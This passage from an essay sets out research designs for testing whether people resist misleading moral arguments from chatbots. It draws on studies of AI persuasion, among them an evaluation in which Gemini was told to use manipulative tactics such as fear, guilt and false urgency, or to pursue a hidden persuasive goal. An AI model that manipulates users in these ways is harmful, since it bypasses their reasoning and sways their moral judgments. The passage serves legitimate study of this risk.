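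Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, ran the closest published test. They showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news articles, half of which contained one of eight common fallacies, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation. One fallacious comment argued that people should keep fearing snakes because the tradition has saved many lives in Nepal. For each article, some participants saw a fallacious comment and others saw a sound one. Participants rated each comment's logic from 1 to 5.

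Sound comments got an average rating of 3.84. Fallacious ones without a label got 2.40, about 1.4 points lower. When a label said that a human had written the comments, the fallacious ones got 3.35 and the gap shrank to about half a point. People were therefore less critical of comments labeled as human-written, but an "AI" label barely changed the ratings.

The same study had three language models rate the comments. As with true and false headlines, the important measure is the gap between the ratings for sound and fallacious comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fallacies the lowest average rating (2.19), but it gave sound comments only 2.85, a gap of 0.66. Gemini 2.5 Flash distinguished them better, giving fallacies 2.35 and sound comments 3.59, a gap of 1.24.

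Nahar and colleagues gave participants a short introduction to fallacies, then measured whether they could recognise bad reasoning when asked to look for it. Recognising bad reasoning is a different skill from not being swayed by it. In the laptop experiment, people rated AdviceAI's quality highest after good reasons, lower after none and lowest after absurd ones, yet their own judgments moved almost as far without reasons as with good ones. People may notice that an argument is weak and still move towards its conclusion, so a good test would record both how they rate the argument and how far their judgments move.

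Three hypothetical readers show why researchers need both the side-swap test and the flaw-discrimination test. The figures are points on a 100-point scale, and I assume each reader's view moves equally far in either direction.

| Reader | Movement after a sound argument | Movement after a flawed one | Side-swap gap with flawed arguments | Flaw-discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
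| Credulous | 15 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Discerning | 15 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The stubborn reader has the best possible side-swap score and a flaw-discrimination score of zero. A company that used only the side-swap test might conclude that all its users should be like this reader. Using only the flaw-discrimination test would also be a mistake, because it can't detect the harm a chatbot does by choosing a side arbitrarily. The discerning reader moves 15 points after any sound argument, so a chatbot that argued well for a random side could leave two such readers 30 points apart.

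### Hearing both sides

Researchers can also give everyone both arguments and vary only the order. Suppose hearing an argument for pushing triples someone's odds that pushing is right, and hearing one against it halves them. Odds that start at 2:3 end at 1:1 either way, because multiplication doesn't depend on order. If people's final judgments do depend on the order, something other than the arguments must be influencing them.

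Suppose 63% of one group approve of the push after hearing the argument for it, and 25% of another group approve after hearing the argument against it. Each group then hears the other side, and approval settles at 48% in the first group and 40% in the second. The gap has fallen from 38 points to 8, so the second argument undid most of the effect of hearing only one side. Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order of cases in this way, but none of the chatbot experiments described so far varied the order of opposing arguments.

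Some people stick with the first argument they hear, while others believe whoever spoke last. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex describes believing the latest argument when he read a book of pseudohistory. The book seemed obviously correct, then the rebuttals did, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on. If half of each group stuck with the first argument and half followed the last, approval would end at 44% in both groups, the average of 63 and 25. The order gap would be 0 even though everyone had followed one of the two arguments. Researchers could detect this by asking for a judgment after each argument, but a stubborn person would still get a perfect score by never changing their answer.

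A more ambitious benchmark is what each person would think after considering the question properly. John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state someone reaches by adjusting their principles and their judgments about particular cases until they fit together. A researcher could approximate it by having people spend several hours on a dilemma, with the best arguments on both sides, related cases and a chance to ask questions. The researcher would measure how far a misleading argument had moved each person from the view they eventually reached.

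Suppose Mia and Tom both rate the push at 30 out of 100, then both rate it at 60 after a one-sided argument for it.

| | Before | After the one-sided argument | After hearing both sides at length | Distance from final view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 30 | 60 | 35 | Rises from 5 to 25 |
| Tom | 30 | 60 | 58 | Falls from 28 to 2 |

The argument moved Mia and Tom equally far, but it led Mia away from her considered view and Tom towards his. This is the only measure here that separates being misled from learning something in this way, and it doesn't require anyone to say whether pushing is right. It also allows Mia and Tom to reach different conclusions.

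The weak point is the long session, because whoever prepares it could slant it. The one-sided argument might also affect the final view, in which case Tom may have ended at 58 only because the argument was still influencing him. Researchers could randomly assign some people to skip the one-sided argument and go straight to the long session, then compare group averages instead of individuals. They could also have two independent teams prepare sessions and see whether similar people reach about the same final view. If people averaged 35 after one team's sessions and 55 after the other's, neither team's sessions would be much use as a benchmark. The order effects among philosophers are a reason for caution, although those philosophers reflected for seconds rather than hours.

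A stable equilibrium isn't necessarily a good one, because a person's cruel values can be consistent with each other. This measure can show that an argument led someone away from their considered values, but not that those values deserve respect.

### Cases that almost everyone agrees about

Researchers could also use moral questions that are barely contested and treat the widely accepted answer as correct. For example, hardly anyone thinks that Thomson's surgeon may cut up a healthy visitor to save five patients. Researchers could have a chatbot argue that he may, and count anyone it persuades as misled.

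Suppose 97% of people say the surgeon may not do it when they judge without advice, 88% say so after the chatbot's argument, and 94% say so after the same argument with a safeguard. The argument lowered that share by 9 points, and the safeguard restored 6 of them. Researchers could also have the chatbot argue for the usual verdict on other cases, to check that the safeguard doesn't just make people disagree with everything the chatbot argues.

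People may resist misleading arguments in near-consensus cases because their minds are already made up. A reader who easily rejects the argument for the surgeon's plan might still accept whatever a chatbot says about the bridge. Resistance in near-consensus cases is therefore weak evidence of resistance in contested ones. Failure would still be worrying, because people who can be talked into the surgeon's plan are unlikely to do better on harder questions.

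Consensus can also be wrong. As a reader commented on the Slate Star Codex essay, only one justice dissented when the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation in *Buck v. Bell*. A test that used the educated opinion of the time as its answer key would have marked the dissenter as misled. Researchers should probably choose cases on which people from many moral traditions agree, and treat the answer key as provisional.

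Cases with an agreed answer might be more useful for teaching people how far to trust a chatbot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed factual questions with a model that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right model 38%.

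Contested moral questions never provide such feedback. But a user who has just watched a chatbot argue smoothly for the surgeon's plan has learned something about how far to trust its arguments on other questions. It is unknown whether people would apply this lesson to the bridge case, and the AdviceAI results give some reason to doubt it.

### Taking the recommendation back

After people have judged a dilemma, researchers could tell them that a coin toss decided which side the chatbot took and ask them to judge the dilemma again. The part of their shift that came from trusting the recommendation should then disappear.

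Suppose approval of the push is 63% in one group and 25% in the other, and after the disclosure it is 50% and 38%. The gap has fallen from 38 points to 12, so about two-thirds of the influence has gone. It is hard to say whether the remaining 12 points are a failure, because people may have learned a good reason that they are entitled to keep.

The benchmark is clearer when the chatbot gives only a recommendation. Krügel and colleagues found a gap of 54 points in that case. Once people learn that a coin chose the recommendation, almost none of the gap should remain, though a little might because the recommendation may have prompted some people to think of reasons of their own. If 30 of the 54 points remained after the disclosure, that would be strong evidence that people can't simply disregard advice they no longer trust.

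People taking this test may go back to their first answer because the researcher seems to want them to, or overcorrect and move past it. Some would change their answer anyway if asked twice, so another group should answer again without the disclosure. There is also reason to expect the disclosure to have little effect, since participants who wrote with a slanted assistant kept their shifted attitudes even after Williams-Ceci and her colleagues told them about the slant.

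### Counting manipulative tactics

All the measures so far require people to take part. Examining the chatbot's text would be much cheaper, and Google DeepMind has tried this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the harm in the process of manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning, from the harm in its outcome. It measures the process by counting uses of eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency.

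The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or health supplements, while others read cards that also favoured one side. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or make up information. They used a second language model, which they checked against thousands of human annotations, to detect the tactics in the policy conversations. It detected at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the first version and 8.8% from the second.

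Tactics were not a good guide to influence. On policy questions, both versions persuaded people more than the cards did, but the first was not significantly more persuasive than the second, even though it used more tactics. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those whose conversations disparaged outsiders or cast doubt on the person's surroundings were more likely to. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting.

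The count is even harder to interpret on moral questions. A chatbot that says "you would be letting your uncle down" appeals to guilt but also states the main reason to keep the promise. The selfish laptop advice, which never mentions the promise, would probably score 0 because its tone is calm and pleasant. Counting tactics can help a developer find crude pressure before releasing a model, but it can't measure resistance, which depends on how the reader responds. Akbulut and colleagues themselves recommend evaluating the process and the outcome separately.

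### A stress test, worked through

Suppose a company wants to know whether a ten-minute lesson protects its users from misleading moral arguments. The lesson teaches people to check whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given for it. Nobody has run the following test, but most of its parts come from the experiments above.

The researchers recruit 1,200 people and ask them to rate five contested dilemmas and the surgeon case on a scale from 0 to 100. A week later, a randomly chosen half get the lesson. The other half get a ten-minute lesson on something unrelated, such as writing clear emails, so that both groups spend the same time and effort. The week's delay, which Lyu and colleagues also used, makes it harder for people just to repeat their earlier answers.

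**Materials.** Each contested dilemma comes with four short arguments, one sound and one flawed on each side. The sound and flawed versions differ by as few words as possible. A panel that includes both utilitarian and Kantian philosophers judges whether each conclusion follows, and the researchers drop any pair on which the panel disagrees. They also check that the flawed versions don't use more manipulative tactics than the sound ones.

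Each participant reads a sound argument for the act in one dilemma, a sound argument against it in another, a flawed argument for it in a third, a flawed argument against it in a fourth, and no argument in a fifth. These treatments are assigned to dilemmas at random, except in the surgeon case, where everyone reads a flawed argument for the killing. Participants rate each dilemma again after reading, and only then say whether they thought the argument's conclusion followed.

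The main score is how far people move towards the side they read, averaged over arguments for and against. If people drift in one direction just because they are answering a second time, the drift raises the score for one side's arguments and lowers it for the other's, so it cancels out in the average. Answers to the dilemma without an argument show how large the drift is, and whether one side's arguments moved people more than the other's.

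The table shows two invented outcomes for the lesson. The side-swap gap is twice the average movement.

| | Movement after sound arguments | Movement after flawed arguments | Side-swap gap (sound / flawed) | Flaw-discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated lesson | 12 | 10 | 24 / 20 | 2 |
| Reasoning lesson, if it sharpens judgment | 11 | 4 | 22 / 8 | 7 |
| Reasoning lesson, if it only breeds suspicion | 4 | 2 | 8 / 4 | 2 |

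In the middle row, people still respond to good arguments and mostly ignore the flawed ones. In the bottom row, they have stopped listening to good arguments almost as much as to bad ones, and they are no better at telling them apart. Yet the side-swap gaps alone make the lesson look most successful in the bottom row.

The researchers should decide in advance what counts as success. If changes in people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' flaw-discrimination scores is about 3 points. The company could reasonably require a rise of at least 5 points in that score, with at most a small drop in how far sound arguments move people. The analysis should include everyone, even people who misremember the advice.

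The results would apply only to this kind of flaw. To test a lesson on spotting omissions, the researchers would need pairs of arguments that differ in what they leave out, such as laptop advice with and without the promise.

Participants will believe they are getting ordinary advice, so they need to agree to some deception before they start. Jones and colleagues disclosed in their consent form that the study would involve some deception, and Landes and colleagues recruited only people who had already agreed to join studies involving deception. Agreeing to deception may make participants warier than ordinary users, but it should affect both groups equally.

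At the end, the researchers tell everyone that the side each argument took was chosen at random, point out the argument's flaws and show them a sound argument for the other side. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure people understood their debriefing. After the debriefing, participants rate the dilemmas again. If ratings are still far apart between people who were given arguments for opposite sides, the researchers should spend longer on the debriefing, for instance by letting people discuss the dilemmas with someone who knows both sides.

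To see whether the lesson lasts, the researchers could invite people back two weeks later. They should use new dilemmas and arguments, so that they can debrief everyone after the first session without letting people do well in the second just by remembering the old flaws.
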